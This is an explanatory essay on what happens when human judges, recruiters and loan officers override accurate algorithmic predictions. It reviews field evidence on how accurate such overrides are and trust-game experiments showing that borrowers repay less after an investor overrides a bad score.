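# Human override of accurate algorithmic recommendations and its effects on trust and reciprocity

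## What an override is and what people can read into it

Many organisations now give their decision-makers predictions from an algorithm, such as how well an applicant will do the job, whether a borrower will repay, or whether a defendant on bail will reoffend. A person usually still makes the decision, and sometimes overrides the prediction by deciding against it. Suppose a hiring test with a good record rates an applicant as likely to perform poorly, and the manager sees the rating but hires the applicant anyway. A few weeks into the job, the new employee learns about the rating and that the manager had seen it. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, start from nearly this case and ask whether the discovery changes how well the employee works.

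An employee hired through an override might work harder for a manager who took a chance on them, or might conclude that the manager doesn't much care who fills the job. Neither reaction depends on whether the hire was a good decision. The employee may see a poor decision as a sign of confidence and work harder in return, or see a well-reasoned one as careless. Whether the override was accurate, what people inferred from it, and how they then behaved are therefore separate questions.

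### Overrides for and against, and what accuracy means

An override is a human decision that departs from an algorithmic recommendation the decision-maker has seen. The recommendation can be a prediction, a score or a proposed decision. A manager who hires a low scorer without opening the test results has not overridden anything, so an employee who knows this has no override to interpret.

An override can favour an applicant, as when an employer hires a low scorer, or go against them, as when an employer turns down a high scorer. An applicant who is hired can reciprocate by working hard, whereas one who is rejected can mostly only complain, appeal or go elsewhere. People can also see how well the low scorer does the job, but nobody finds out how the high scorer would have done.

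An accurate algorithm is one that is right more often than the human decider over many cases, but it can still make a lot of errors. In one experiment in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey), participants forecast how high-school students had ranked on a maths test and could use a statistical model. The model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, yet participants who used it did better than those who relied on themselves.

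An algorithm's overall accuracy also doesn't show whether a given override is right, because deciders choose which cases to override. Suppose a test is right about 80 of 100 applicants, and a manager working alone would be right about 65. She follows the test for 90 applicants and overrides it for 10. If she is right about seven of those 10, she and the test together get 84 right, which is better than the test alone. If she is right about three, they get 76. The averages of 80 and 65 don't show which will happen, because the result depends on which 10 applicants she picks. Field data are needed to show how well real deciders pick.

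The employee can't do this calculation, because they see only one case and have their own views about it. An employee who is confident of being good at the job will think the test was wrong and the manager simply noticed the error.

### The investment game

Effort at work is hard to measure and has many causes, so experimenters often have people exchange money instead. *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) introduced the standard tool, the investment game, also called the trust game. In the version that Bauer and Gill use, an investor has 10 units and either keeps them all or sends them all to a borrower. If the investor keeps them, the game ends and the borrower gets nothing. If the investor sends them, they become 30, and the borrower returns any amount from 0 to 30 and keeps the rest. Returning 15 splits the money evenly. The investor gains from sending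 only if the borrower returns more than 10.

A borrower who cares only about money returns nothing. An investor who foresees this keeps the 10 units, and the pair misses out on the 20 they could have gained.

People mostly don't play that way. In the original experiment, both players started with $10, and the first could send any part of it, once, to a stranger who would never learn their identity. This ruled out reputation, contracts and the threat of punishment as reasons to behave well. EconPort's handbook entry *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* reports that 30 of 32 first movers sent something, and that the average across all 32 was $5.16. Of the 28 second movers whose partner had sent more than a dollar, 12 returned a dollar or nothing, while about four in ten returned more than their partner had sent. First movers who sent the full $10 roughly broke even, getting back $10.20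 on average.

Researchers conventionally read the amount sent as trust and the amount returned as trustworthiness. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game* (Duncan, Sganzerla and colleagues, 2025) describes trust as making oneself vulnerable in the expectation that others will reciprocate. The amount sent is an imperfect measure of this, since an investor may also send money out of generosity, without expecting any of it back, as *Reciprocal Motives* points out. The borrower, like the researcher, has to guess why the investor sent the money.

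In the hiring example, the manager is the investor, the job offer is the 10 units, and the employee's effort is the amount returned. The investor sees an algorithm's prediction of whether this borrower will return more than 10 before choosing. The game has only one round, so it doesn't show how trust changes over time. Duncan and colleagues pooled 68 studies in which investors met the same partners repeatedly, and found that the partner's actual rate of return was by far the strongest influence on how the investor's trust changed. If employees learn about managers in a similar way, months of ordinary conduct could easily outweigh one override.

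### Kindness, expectation and excuse

Borrowers return something partly out of reciprocity, which means answering kind treatment with kindness and unkind treatment with unkindness, even when doing so leaves them worse off. People may judge kindness by the result of the treatment or by the intention behind it. *Testing theories of fairness* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2008) separates the two with an experiment. Two players started with 12 points each. The first could give up to 6 points, which the experimenter tripled, or take up to 6. The second could then reward the first player by handing over points, or spend points to destroy three times as many of the first player's. In some pairs the first player chose the move. In others the experimenter chose it by rolling dice in front of the second player, with odds that matched the choices people had made in an earlier run of the game.

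When a person chose to give 6 points, the second player gave back 6.55 on average. When the dice produced the identical gift, the second player gave back 1.39. When the first player lost the second player 6 points by taking them, the second player took away 8.09 points in retaliation if the move was deliberate and 1.43 if the dice had decided it. The groups were small (33 second players in one, 23 in the other), but gaps of that size are unlikely to be due to chance. The outcome alone still had some effect, as nearly 40% of the second players in the dice group rewarded or punished at least one move.

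So the employee's gratitude should depend on how much they owe the job to the manager. An employee with a good rating can credit the test, but one with a bad rating can't, because the manager could easily have said no. Falk and colleagues also describe bargaining games in which one player offered to keep 8 points out of 10 and leave 2 for the other. Responders rejected that offer 44% of the time when the proposer could have split the points evenly, and 9% of the time when the only alternative was keeping all 10. People judge the same act differently depending on what else the person could have done, and a bad score makes it obvious that the manager could have rejected the employee.

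Someone may also return money because they believe the investor expects it. This is a second-order belief, meaning a belief about another person's belief. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, used such beliefs to model guilt, building on work by Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti (1989) on games in which a player's satisfaction depends on beliefs as well as money. In their game, the second player either keeps $14 and leaves the first with nothing, or takes $10 and gives the first a five-in-six chance of $12, worth $10 on average.

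Let *b* be the second player's estimate of how likely the first player thinks cooperation is. The second player then believes that the first expects 10*b* dollars and would be disappointed by that amount if the second kept everything. If *g* measures the second player's sensitivity to guilt, keeping everything is worth 14 − 10*gb*. Cooperating is worth 10, so it is better whenever *gb* exceeds 0.4. Someone with *g* = 0.5 cooperates if *b* is 0.9 (keeping is worth 9.5) and keeps the money if *b* is 0.5 (keeping is worth 11.5). The person's character and the sums at stake are the same in both cases, so the choice changes only because the guess about the first player's expectations does.

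Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, summarises the results as showing that second players' beliefs about what the first expected predicted trustworthy behaviour. This correlation is weaker evidence of causation than it looks, because people who already intend to cooperate may naturally assume that others expect it.

If guilt depends on a guess, people may guess whatever suits them. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, called uncertainty "moral wiggle room" when it lets people act selfishly without feeling that they did wrong. Their participants chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. The choice also gave another person either $1 or $5, and participants could click a button to see which option gave which amount. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, report that 44% of these participants chose without clicking, and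 that 45% of 3,332 people did the same across 14 published studies of the same game.

I would not lean on that figure too hard... 

is a fair paraphrase of the rest of their review. The rate runs from 16% to 73% between studies, some participants were probably just inattentive, and a few experiments in settings built on trust found no effect at all. That last result is awkward for anyone who wants to carry the idea over to the investment game. An override also differs from the original set-up in that there is no button to avoid. The uncertainty is about the decider's motive, and the recipient couldn't remove it by looking.

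Procedural fairness is how fair people find the process behind a decision, apart from its outcome. Modern research on it began with John Thibaut and Laurens Walker's book *Procedural Justice* (1975), which compared ways of settling disputes and found that people care about having control over how their case is presented. An override can make the process seem more fair or less fair. The employee may be glad that a person looked beyond their rating, but a rejected applicant with a better rating may want to know why the manager set the test aside for someone else.

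### Four readings of the same favour

The employee knows that they were rated badly and that the manager hired them anyway. They could interpret the manager's decision in at least four ways.

The manager may trust the employee. On this reading, the manager knowingly took a risk and hopes it pays off, so both gratitude and guilt would push the employee to work hard. Or the manager may know something the algorithm doesn't, say from the interview or a former colleague. The hire then looks more like good business than a favour, which weakens the case for gratitude. But the manager still expects good work, so the employee would still feel guilty about disappointing them.

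A third possibility is that the manager distrusts machines and gave the rating no weight. The employee then has no brave decision to be grateful for and learns little beyond what the job offer already conveyed. Bauer and Gill use the term "second-order algorithm aversion" for a recipient's belief that other people prefer human advice to an algorithm's. The fourth reading is that the manager does not care how the employee behaves. This reading best suits an employee who wants to do little work, because a manager who expects nothing is hard to disappoint.

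A borrower with no wish to fool themselves can also reach the fourth reading through ordinary probability. In an invented example, 20 of 100 lenders are indifferent to what borrowers do and always lend. The other 80 are careful, and lend 60% of the time when they have no score and 10% of the time after seeing a bad one. Without a score, 20 indifferent and 48 careful lenders make the loan, so the chance that a borrower's lender is indifferent is 20 in 68, or about 29%. After a bad score, the 20 indifferent lenders still lend but only 8 careful ones do, so the chance rises to 20 in 28, or about 71%.

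This feeds straight into the borrower's second-order beliefs. Suppose further that careful lenders expect 15 units back and indifferent ones expect none. The return that the borrower thinks the lender expects, averaged over both types, falls from about 10.6 units to about 4.3. (Borrowers in Bauer and Gill's experiment did repay less after an investor overrode a bad score, though that alone doesn't show that they reasoned like this.)

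The weak point of the example is the assumption that indifferent lenders ignore the score. Somebody who doesn't care about the outcome might well follow the machine's recommendation, because that takes the least effort. If indifferent lenders always lend when there is no score, but only 5% of the time after a bad one, then one indifferent lender and 8 careful ones make the loan. The chance that the lender is indifferent drops from 29% to 11%, which makes the override good evidence that the lender cares.

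A bad score reduces careful lenders' rate of lending from 60% to 10%, or one sixth of what it was. If indifferent lenders cut back by a smaller proportion, an override makes indifference more likely, and if they cut back by a larger one, it makes indifference less likely. If careful lenders distrust the algorithm so much that they lend 60% of the time regardless, and indifferent lenders always lend, the probability of indifference stays at 29% and the borrower learns nothing about it from the bad score. The details of the job therefore probably matter a good deal. For example, an indifferent lender is unlikely to bother with an override that requires a written justification and a supervisor's signature.

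### Why deciders override or comply

The plausibility of each reading depends partly on why people override algorithms, and research has found both reluctance and willingness to rely on them. Algorithm aversion is reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better than the human alternative. Dietvorst and colleagues trace some of it to a belief that algorithms are better on average but too rigid, and that people are better at spotting exceptions. In their forecasting experiment, only 32% of participants chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, against 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could replace half of them. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) gave the opposite tendency its name. Participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then all received the same advice, 163 pounds. They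 moved 45% of the way towards it when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people. The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that the best-known aversion study, from 2015, concerned people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes, and that participants who had not watched it tended to prefer the algorithm. Appreciation also faded when people weighed the algorithm against their own judgment, and experienced forecasters took less of its advice than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate. Both conditions apply to managers, judges and loan officers, who are experienced and weigh the algorithm against their own judgment.

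## Judges, hiring managers and loan officers who overrule accurate predictions

Suppose a judge releases a defendant despite a bad risk score, and the defendant later learns of the score. The defendant can take the release as a sign that the judge noticed something good about them if judges who do this are usually right, but the release is weak evidence of anything about them if judges are mostly guessing. Several groups of researchers have used court, personnel and loan records to test how often such decisions are right. On the whole, judges and recruiters do badly when they overrule predictions, and lenders do somewhat better.

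### Outcomes that nobody observes

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge receives a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest before the case ends. A new-arrest score of 6 produces a recommendation to detain. All other defendants get a recommendation to release, with or without regular check-ins. Judges can override either recommendation for any reason. They generally decide from the report, before a video hearing that usually lasts less than five minutes.

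By law, bail judges in the city may consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, and this single standard makes their accuracy easier to measure. They overrode 18% of recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. The algorithm recommended detention in only about 16% of cases, so overrides in a defendant's favour were nearly as common as overrides against.

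A detained defendant has no chance to skip court or reoffend, a difficulty researchers call the selective labels problem. In an invented example, a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants. The algorithm would also have released 80, made up of 70 whom the judge released and 10 whom the judge detained. Of the 70 whom both would release, 9 commit misconduct. Of the 10 whom only the judge would release, 3 do. The misconduct rate among the defendants the judge released is therefore 12 in 80, or 15%.

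The 80 people the algorithm would have released consist of the 70 agreed cases and another 10 whom the judge kept in jail. If none of those 10 would have misbehaved, the algorithm's rate is 9 in 80 (11%). If all of them would have, it is 19 in 80 (24%). The judge beat the algorithm if more than 3 of the 10 would have misbehaved, but nobody can tell from the court's records whether they would have. Using only the 70 people whose outcomes are known gives the algorithm a rate of 13%, which is too low if the judge detained the other 10 because they really were more dangerous, as may be the case.

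The real records are just as inconclusive. When Angelova and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes with the best and worst cases, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

Their solution relies on how the court assigns judges. The judges work rotating shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time and place are assigned to judges almost at random. Each judge therefore sees a similar mix of defendants, but some judges are far more lenient than others. Suppose that in the example a second judge sees a comparable 100 defendants and releases all 80 of those the algorithm favours, and 11 of them commit misconduct. Then about 2 of the first judge's missing 10 would also have committed misconduct. The algorithm's misconduct rate is about 14%, slightly better than the first judge's.

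Not every judge releases everyone below a given score, so for people below that score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those the judge released. They fitted a line through these points and read off the misconduct rate at a release rate of 100%. They repeated this at a range of score cut-offs to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate they found among the judges.

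The last step compares each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If *M* is the misconduct rate under a judge's decisions and *A* is the rate when the algorithm releases the same share of people, then *M* − *A* is positive when the judge's overrides make decisions less accurate. Because the release rate is held fixed, *M* − *A* is zero for a judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is riskiest and overrides it only to release more people.

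### Nine bail judges in ten

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase. An estimated 69% of them did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random. That last figure has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be around half, but a cruder comparison points the same way. Of the people the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct. Had the city released everybody, the estimated rate would have been 14.7%, give or take a point. (There would still have been more misconduct in total, since more people would have been free.)

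The whole result depends on extending the line through the judges to 100%, which makes that step the obvious one to attack. The researchers also tried extending it only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off and assuming the best or worst about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The results hardly changed when misconduct meant only violent arrests, or when the researchers weighted each offence by its cost to society, so the judges probably didn't do worse just because they had different aims, such as preventing violent crime rather than missed court dates. The inaccurate judges were not trading accuracy for racial fairness either, because the judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy tended to beat it on fairness as well.

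Estimates for individual judges are noisy, so any sorting of them is rough, but the differences between judges aren't just luck. After an adjustment for noise, performance in the first half of a judge's cases correlates at 0.64 with performance in the second half. The better group lowered misconduct by 1.5 points relative to the algorithm, and the worse group raised it by 3.5. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at the same risk scores, and for defendants who looked alike on everything the algorithm takes into account. Experience, gender, race and party made no detectable difference to which group a judge fell into, but judges who had been police officers were 25 points less likely to be in the better group.

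The better and worse judges seem to differ in how they use information that the algorithm lacks. The worse judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicts much, and more willing to release people with aggravating factors on their report, which do predict misconduct. They also overreacted to unrelated cases. After a defendant released on bail was arrested for a serious violent crime, the worse judges cut their release rate for other defendants by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while the better judges hardly changed theirs. Across all the judges, the extra people detained were mostly low-risk, and misconduct among those released did not detectably fall.

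The worse judges set cash bail 10 percentage points more often, while the better ones more often ordered drug and alcohol conditions or supervision. Some of the better judges' advantage may therefore come from conditions that work rather than from more accurate predictions about whom to release. When the researchers surveyed 28 of the judges, the worse group reported giving more weight to race, and the better group to mental health, addiction and money. The sample is small, but the answers fit the court records.

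Skilled and unskilled judges override the algorithm equally often, so an override doesn't help defendants tell which kind of judge they have. If one judge in ten is skilled, a defendant who benefits from an override still has a one-in-ten chance of having a skilled judge. The conditions of release are more informative, since a judge who orders treatment is somewhat more likely to be skilled than one who demands cash.

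An override can be generous even when it is inaccurate, because judges have reasons to follow the algorithm that are unrelated to accuracy. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct barely changed. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, which is consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges face for their decisions. Presumably a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice can point to it if things go wrong. Without that protection, a judge who releases someone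 against its advice takes a personal risk on the defendant, even when the prediction behind the override is poor.

### Recruiters who hire against a test

Recruiters interview applicants, so they may know things that a test misses. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) examined this in *Discretion in Hiring*, using data from 15 firms hiring for simple service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green (48% of applicants), yellow (32%) or red (20%). The firms showed recruiters the rating and encouraged them to use it, but left the choice to them. The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed, which mattered to firms because the median worker left after 99 days, including several weeks of paid training. The test clearly contained useful information, since people hired after its introduction stayed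 about 25% longer.

The researchers counted an exception each time a recruiter hired someone over a better-rated applicant who went unhired. Suppose 10 applicants rated green and 10 with the lower rating of yellow compete for four vacancies. A recruiter who hires three greens and one yellow makes seven exceptions, one for each green left unhired. Hiring four yellows would make 40, the most possible, so the exception rate is 7 in 40, or 17.5%. The actual average was 22%, and some recruiters had consistently higher rates than others.

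A high exception rate could mean that a recruiter knows a lot or that they choose badly. To tell these apart, Hoffman and colleagues modelled what a recruiter gets from a hire as (1 − *k*)*a* + *kb*, where *a* is the worker's value to the firm, *b* is anything else that appeals to the recruiter, such as a shared hobby or a misleading good impression, and *k* is the weight the recruiter gives to *b*. A recruiter with *k* = 0 makes an exception only when they have good private information, so their exceptions improve the firm's hires. As *k* rises, recruiters make more exceptions and their hires get worse. If the recruiters who make the most exceptions get worse hires, private information can't be the whole explanation for those exceptions.

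Recruiters who overruled a hiring test more often made worse hires. Among recruiters at the same location with similar applicants, those who overruled the test at a rate one standard deviation above average (roughly 10 percentage points) hired people who stayed in the job for about 6% less time. Locations with rates that far above average lost more than half of the gain from introducing the test.

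In hiring, the missing outcomes are those of rejected applicants. A partial check is possible because some applicants whom a recruiter passed over one month got a job at the same place in a later month. Greens, the top-rated applicants, who were hired this way stayed about 4% longer than the yellows, the middle group, hired ahead of them, but that estimate is too noisy to rely on. The evidence is firmer for reds, the lowest-rated group. Greens and yellows who were first passed over for a red and hired later stayed 14% and 12% longer, respectively, than the red did.

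The data record hires but not job offers, so a recruiter whose green candidates all declined looks the same as one who ignored the test. The pattern still held in applicant pools with at least as many green candidates as vacancies, where this should happen less. Recruiters might also have preferred people who would leave sooner but work faster, though output figures for 62,427 workers showed no sign of that.

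This result may not apply to all hiring. These workers did one simple task alone, and an interview may reveal more about a candidate for a complicated job. The recruiters also generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so a grateful employee had little chance to repay the recruiter who took the risk. Recruiters who override often do worse than those who override less, but an occasional override may still be a good idea.

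Unlike the bail defendant, a new employee with a red score could still learn something from it about the recruiter's judgment. Suppose half of recruiters make exceptions for 10% of their hires and the other half for 30%. Then three in four people hired as exceptions were hired by frequent overriders, who have poorer judgment. An employee who knew this should be less inclined to think the recruiter had spotted hidden talent.

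### Lenders who improved on the machine

Evidence from lending is more favourable to human judgment. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a randomised experiment with lenders who extend trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. All the lenders used machine-generated credit scores, and a random half also got a slider to adjust them. Lenders with the slider reduced their credit risk more than those without it, especially on private companies without social media accounts. The machine may have had less information about those companies. Because the slider was randomly assigned, this is stronger evidence than a comparison between lenders who chose how often to override.

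*The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment on loan evaluation, examined when overriding an algorithm helps. Only some of the evaluators could see the main reasons behind the algorithm's recommendations. In an Arizona State University interview about the experiment (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026), co-author Tian Lu says that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that following it was usually sensible. The gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected a specific error, and too much disagreement made decisions worse.

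People were better at choosing which recommendations to overrule when they could see that the algorithm's recommendation conflicted with its reasons. For example, it might recommend refusing a loan while the factors it highlights mostly favour the borrower. Evaluators who could see the reasons didn't disagree much more often than those who couldn't, but more of their overrides were correct. Together with the algorithm, they turned away fewer creditworthy borrowers without approving significantly more who later defaulted. Differences between how people and the algorithm make decisions also led to more disagreement but didn't make it more useful, so a difference of opinion alone is a poor reason to overrule the algorithm.

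In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers at a Chinese small-business lender approved in 2024. An AI system that draws on more than 20,000 variables recommended whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. A randomly assigned officer then spoke to the applicant online for about half an hour and made the final decision. The AI had advised refusing about 61% of the approved loans. Officers also gave larger credit lines than the AI recommended (about 162,000 yuan on average against 127,000), at lower interest rates and for longer. Most of the overrides therefore favoured the borrower, and borrowers in this sample had no reason to see an override as a rare sign of trust.

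The loan officers' decisions earned an average profit of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 under the AI's recommendations. Profit was 9% higher, but credit lines were 27% larger, so much of the gain came from lending more. As a share of the amount lent, the average gain was only 0.2%, and officers reduced the profit on 43% of loans.

Officers added more value when their notes recorded things the AI couldn't easily find out, such as a son willing to help with repayments or an explanation for a lawsuit. Notes about family support were associated with a gain of about half a percentage point of the loan amount. Officers did a full point worse with borrowers from their own home town, which suggests favouritism. They also did worse when they had fallen behind their colleagues' approval numbers, at the busiest hours of the day, and around public holidays. The largest loss,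 about 1.5 points, came with borrowers who already had loans elsewhere. Chen and colleagues attribute this to algorithm aversion, arguing that officers should have known the AI was better at complicated cases. The result may equally show only that officers are bad at complicated cases.

All these figures depend on an estimate of what would have happened under the AI's terms, and Liu (2026), in a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, finds a serious problem with it. The calculation assumes that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's loan would have defaulted on the AI's loan too. Say the AI recommends 100,000 yuan, the officer lends 160,000, and the borrower can't keep up with the payments. The borrower might have managed the smaller loan, but the calculation counts a default against the AI as well. The comparison therefore partly misses the worst mistake an officer can make, lending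 someone more than they can repay. The sample also leaves out applications that the AI would have approved and the officer refused. The company told the researchers that officers rarely did this, and the main patterns held when the researchers looked only at loans unlikely to default. Still, the average gain is only 0.2%, so a modest error in the assumption about defaults could erase it. The evidence on when officers do better or worse seems stronger than the evidence that they help on average.

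Human reviewers can also help by being harsher. LendingClub, an American lending platform, randomly chose some borrowers for a person to verify after its algorithm had assessed them. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) uses loans from 2007 to 2020 to compare these borrowers with others who had identical recorded credit profiles. The reviewed borrowers received significantly higher interest rates, and the size of the human adjustment helped predict who would default, beyond the algorithm's assessment.

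Higher rates can cause defaults by making loans harder to repay. The researchers used a 2016 shock to LendingClub's funding to separate this effect from the borrowers' existing risk, and concluded that the reviewers had mostly identified borrowers who were riskier to begin with. They think the reviewers read the same information differently from the algorithm and added some caution. A person who checks documents may also find new facts, so better reading may not explain all of the reviewers' advantage.

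Lenders sometimes override an algorithm for reasons other than accuracy. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans using an AI's predictions of default. They were more likely to override the profit-maximising recommendation when an explanation showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers. When their bonus depended on repayment, they still asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations, much like participants in the moral wiggle room experiments who chose not to learn how their choices affected others. A borrower who benefits from such an override has good reason to feel fairly treated, whether or not it makes the lender money.

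### Why the overrider may never find out

Even if nine in ten judges would do better to follow the algorithm, they may not notice. A judge who detains someone against the algorithm's advice never learns whether that person would have behaved if released, and researchers are missing the same outcomes.

Judges see what happens when they release defendants against the algorithm's advice, but they can easily misread the results. In the bail study, high-risk defendants whom judges released against the recommendation were 14.8 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct than low-risk defendants whom they released in line with it. Given the overall rate of 15.9%, this implies rates of about 29% and 14%. The algorithm was right that the first group was about twice as risky, but a judge could discover this only by tracking both groups. A judge who looked only at the overrides would see about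 seven in ten defendants stay out of trouble and could easily conclude that the algorithm was too pessimistic.

In *Is Your Machine Better Than You? You May Never Know* (2023), Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan mathematically model the long-run consequences of overruling a machine. A decision-maker supervises the machine over a long series of high-stakes cases, such as whether to perform a biopsy, and revises their opinion of it as results come in, which happens only when they act. A doctor who performs a biopsy the machine recommended learns whether the machine was right, but a doctor who decides against it gets no evidence either way. Because so much is at stake for each patient, the doctor won't order a biopsy they think unnecessary just to test the machine.

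De Véricourt and Gurkan show that a decision-maker may never learn whether a machine is better than they are, however many cases they see. Under some conditions they waver forever, regularly overruling a better machine but never dismissing it. Under others they may come to believe that the machine is better when it isn't. Someone can therefore keep overriding an accurate algorithm for years without being stubborn or disliking machines, even if they update their opinion sensibly on everything they see.

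Better feedback might help. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges which defendants they released later committed misconduct, and Hoffman and colleagues suggest giving recruiters more information about how their hires turn out. The Chinese lender went further and, from July 2024, based half of each officer's evaluation on the default rate of their past loans. Officers' knowledge of family support and business prospects then added more to profits, and home-town ties did less damage. But the losses that Chen and colleagues attribute to algorithm aversion and tiredness grew, so giving officers a stake in the results didn't make them better at knowing when to defer to the algorithm.

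None of these measures covers the people a decision-maker turns away. A recruiter who wrongly rejects a green-rated applicant gets no report on how that person later performs. The applicant may well discover the mistake by doing well in a similar job elsewhere, but has no easy way to tell the recruiter.

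## A lender who invests despite a bad score

Court, personnel and loan records can show how often overrides succeed, but not how the people who benefit from them respond. To measure that response, Bauer and Gill had people play the borrower in an investment game and told some of them that the investor would see a prediction about them before deciding. Borrowers repaid less when the investor had seen a bad prediction and invested anyway. On average, they repaid so little that the investor would have done better to follow the prediction.

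### Five versions of one game

The researchers recruited 707 people online and dropped the 141 who failed an attention check, which left 566. The participants filled in a questionnaire about personal traits without knowing its purpose, so they had no reason to slant their answers. Each then played a single round as the borrower, deciding how much of 30 units to return to an investor who had given up 10. Each unit was worth 10 cents. The researchers matched the borrowers' decisions with those of 25 investors from an earlier pilot study.

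In the control version, borrowers received no prediction. In the other four, they learned that their answers had been used to predict whether they would repay more than 10 units, the point above which the investor gains. A good prediction means more than 10, and a bad one means 10 or less. The prediction came from either an algorithm or human experts. Borrowers also learned either that the investor had seen the prediction before deciding or that the investor knew nothing about it. An investor who knew nothing about a bad prediction could not override it, so comparing the two groups separates the effect of the override from the effect of the score.

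Borrowers chose a repayment for each possible prediction before learning which one they had received, and their pay depended on the choice that matched their real prediction. This let the researchers see how a person with a good score would have reacted to a bad one, which they couldn't have learned from loan records. Borrowers then guessed how much the investor expected back, and earned two extra units if they came within five units of the truth.

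The algorithm was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The researchers trained it on data from 1,048 students at a German university who had played a similar game. On new cases, it was right 63% of the time. It identified 75% of the people who repaid well, and 70% of the people it labelled as good payers did repay well. These figures fit a group in which about 65 in 100 people repay well. Among those 100 people, the model would miss 16 good payers and wrongly approve 21 of the others, making 37 errors, compared with 35 if it had predicted that everybody would repay well.

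Borrowers never learned how accurate the model was, so its limited accuracy couldn't directly affect their choices. They guessed that it was right a little over 60% of the time, which was close to the true rate. But an investor who overrode this model was not rejecting especially good advice.

### From a small profit to a loss

The averages for all five versions, in units, were as follows.

| What the borrower knew | Amount repaid | Amount the borrower thought the investor expected |
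| --- | --- | --- |
| No prediction | 12.15 | 12.56 |
| Good score from algorithm, investor unaware | 13.22 | 13.96 |
| Good score from algorithm, investor had seen it | 13.45 | 13.76 |
| Bad score from algorithm, investor unaware | 10.45 | 9.14 |
| Bad score from algorithm, investor had seen it | 9.13 | 5.79 |
| Good score from experts, investor unaware | 13.58 | 14.44 |
| Good score from experts, investor had seen it | 13.77 | 13.77 |
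| Bad score from experts, investor unaware | 10.74 | 10.27 |
| Bad score from experts, investor had seen it | 12.03 | 6.37 |

With no prediction, investors who sent 10 units made an average profit of 2.15. When only the borrower knew that the algorithm had given a bad score, the average profit fell to 0.45. When investors had seen the score and invested anyway, they lost an average of 0.87. Repayment therefore fell by 3.02 units in total, 1.70 because of the score and 1.32 because of the override.

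The evidence for the override's share is somewhat stronger. The difference between the two groups with bad scores is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.04). After adjustment for borrowers' characteristics, the score alone lowered repayment by 1.40 units (standard error 0.79), which is just about compatible with no effect. Asking the same person what they would repay after a good score and after a bad one also invites two different answers. Control borrowers gave only one answer, so this could distort the estimate of the score's effect. Borrowers in both groups with bad scores gave two, so any such distortion should largely cancel out when those groups are compared. Bauer and Gill also ran a version in which each participant made decisions with no prediction, with a private one and with one the investor had seen, and found a similar pattern.

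Good scores raised repayment by a little over one unit, with no detectable difference between cases where the investor had seen the score and cases where they hadn't. So the investor's knowledge of the score affected repayment only when they invested despite a bad score.

Bauer and Gill call the overall pattern a self-fulfilling prophecy. According to *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term in 1948 for a false belief that comes true because it changes how people behave. The model ranked a randomly chosen good payer above a randomly chosen bad one 56.7% of the time among control borrowers, who never heard about the prediction, and 60.3% of the time among borrowers who knew the investor would see it. Guessing would give 50%. The model was the same in both cases, but some borrowers' behaviour had moved closer to its predictions.

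This would mislead an investor who kept records. Unlike the judges and recruiters of the previous section, who never find out about the people they turn away, this investor sees how each override turns out. Overrides would lose money, and the investor would probably conclude that the model had been right about those borrowers, even though part of the loss came from telling them about it.

### What borrowers thought the investor expected

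Borrowers' guesses about how much the investor expected to get back fell much further than their repayments did, from 12.56 units with no prediction to 9.14 with a private bad score and 5.79 after an override. The last guess is strange because it implies that the investor gave up 10 units expecting to lose money.

Bauer and Gill explain the fall in two steps. The first is anchoring, people's tendency to keep their estimates close to the first figure or label they see. A borrower who sees a bad score takes it as a hint about what people normally repay, even if the investor knows nothing about the score. The second is moral wiggle room, in which the borrower settles on the most convenient explanation for the override, that the investor doesn't much care about being repaid.

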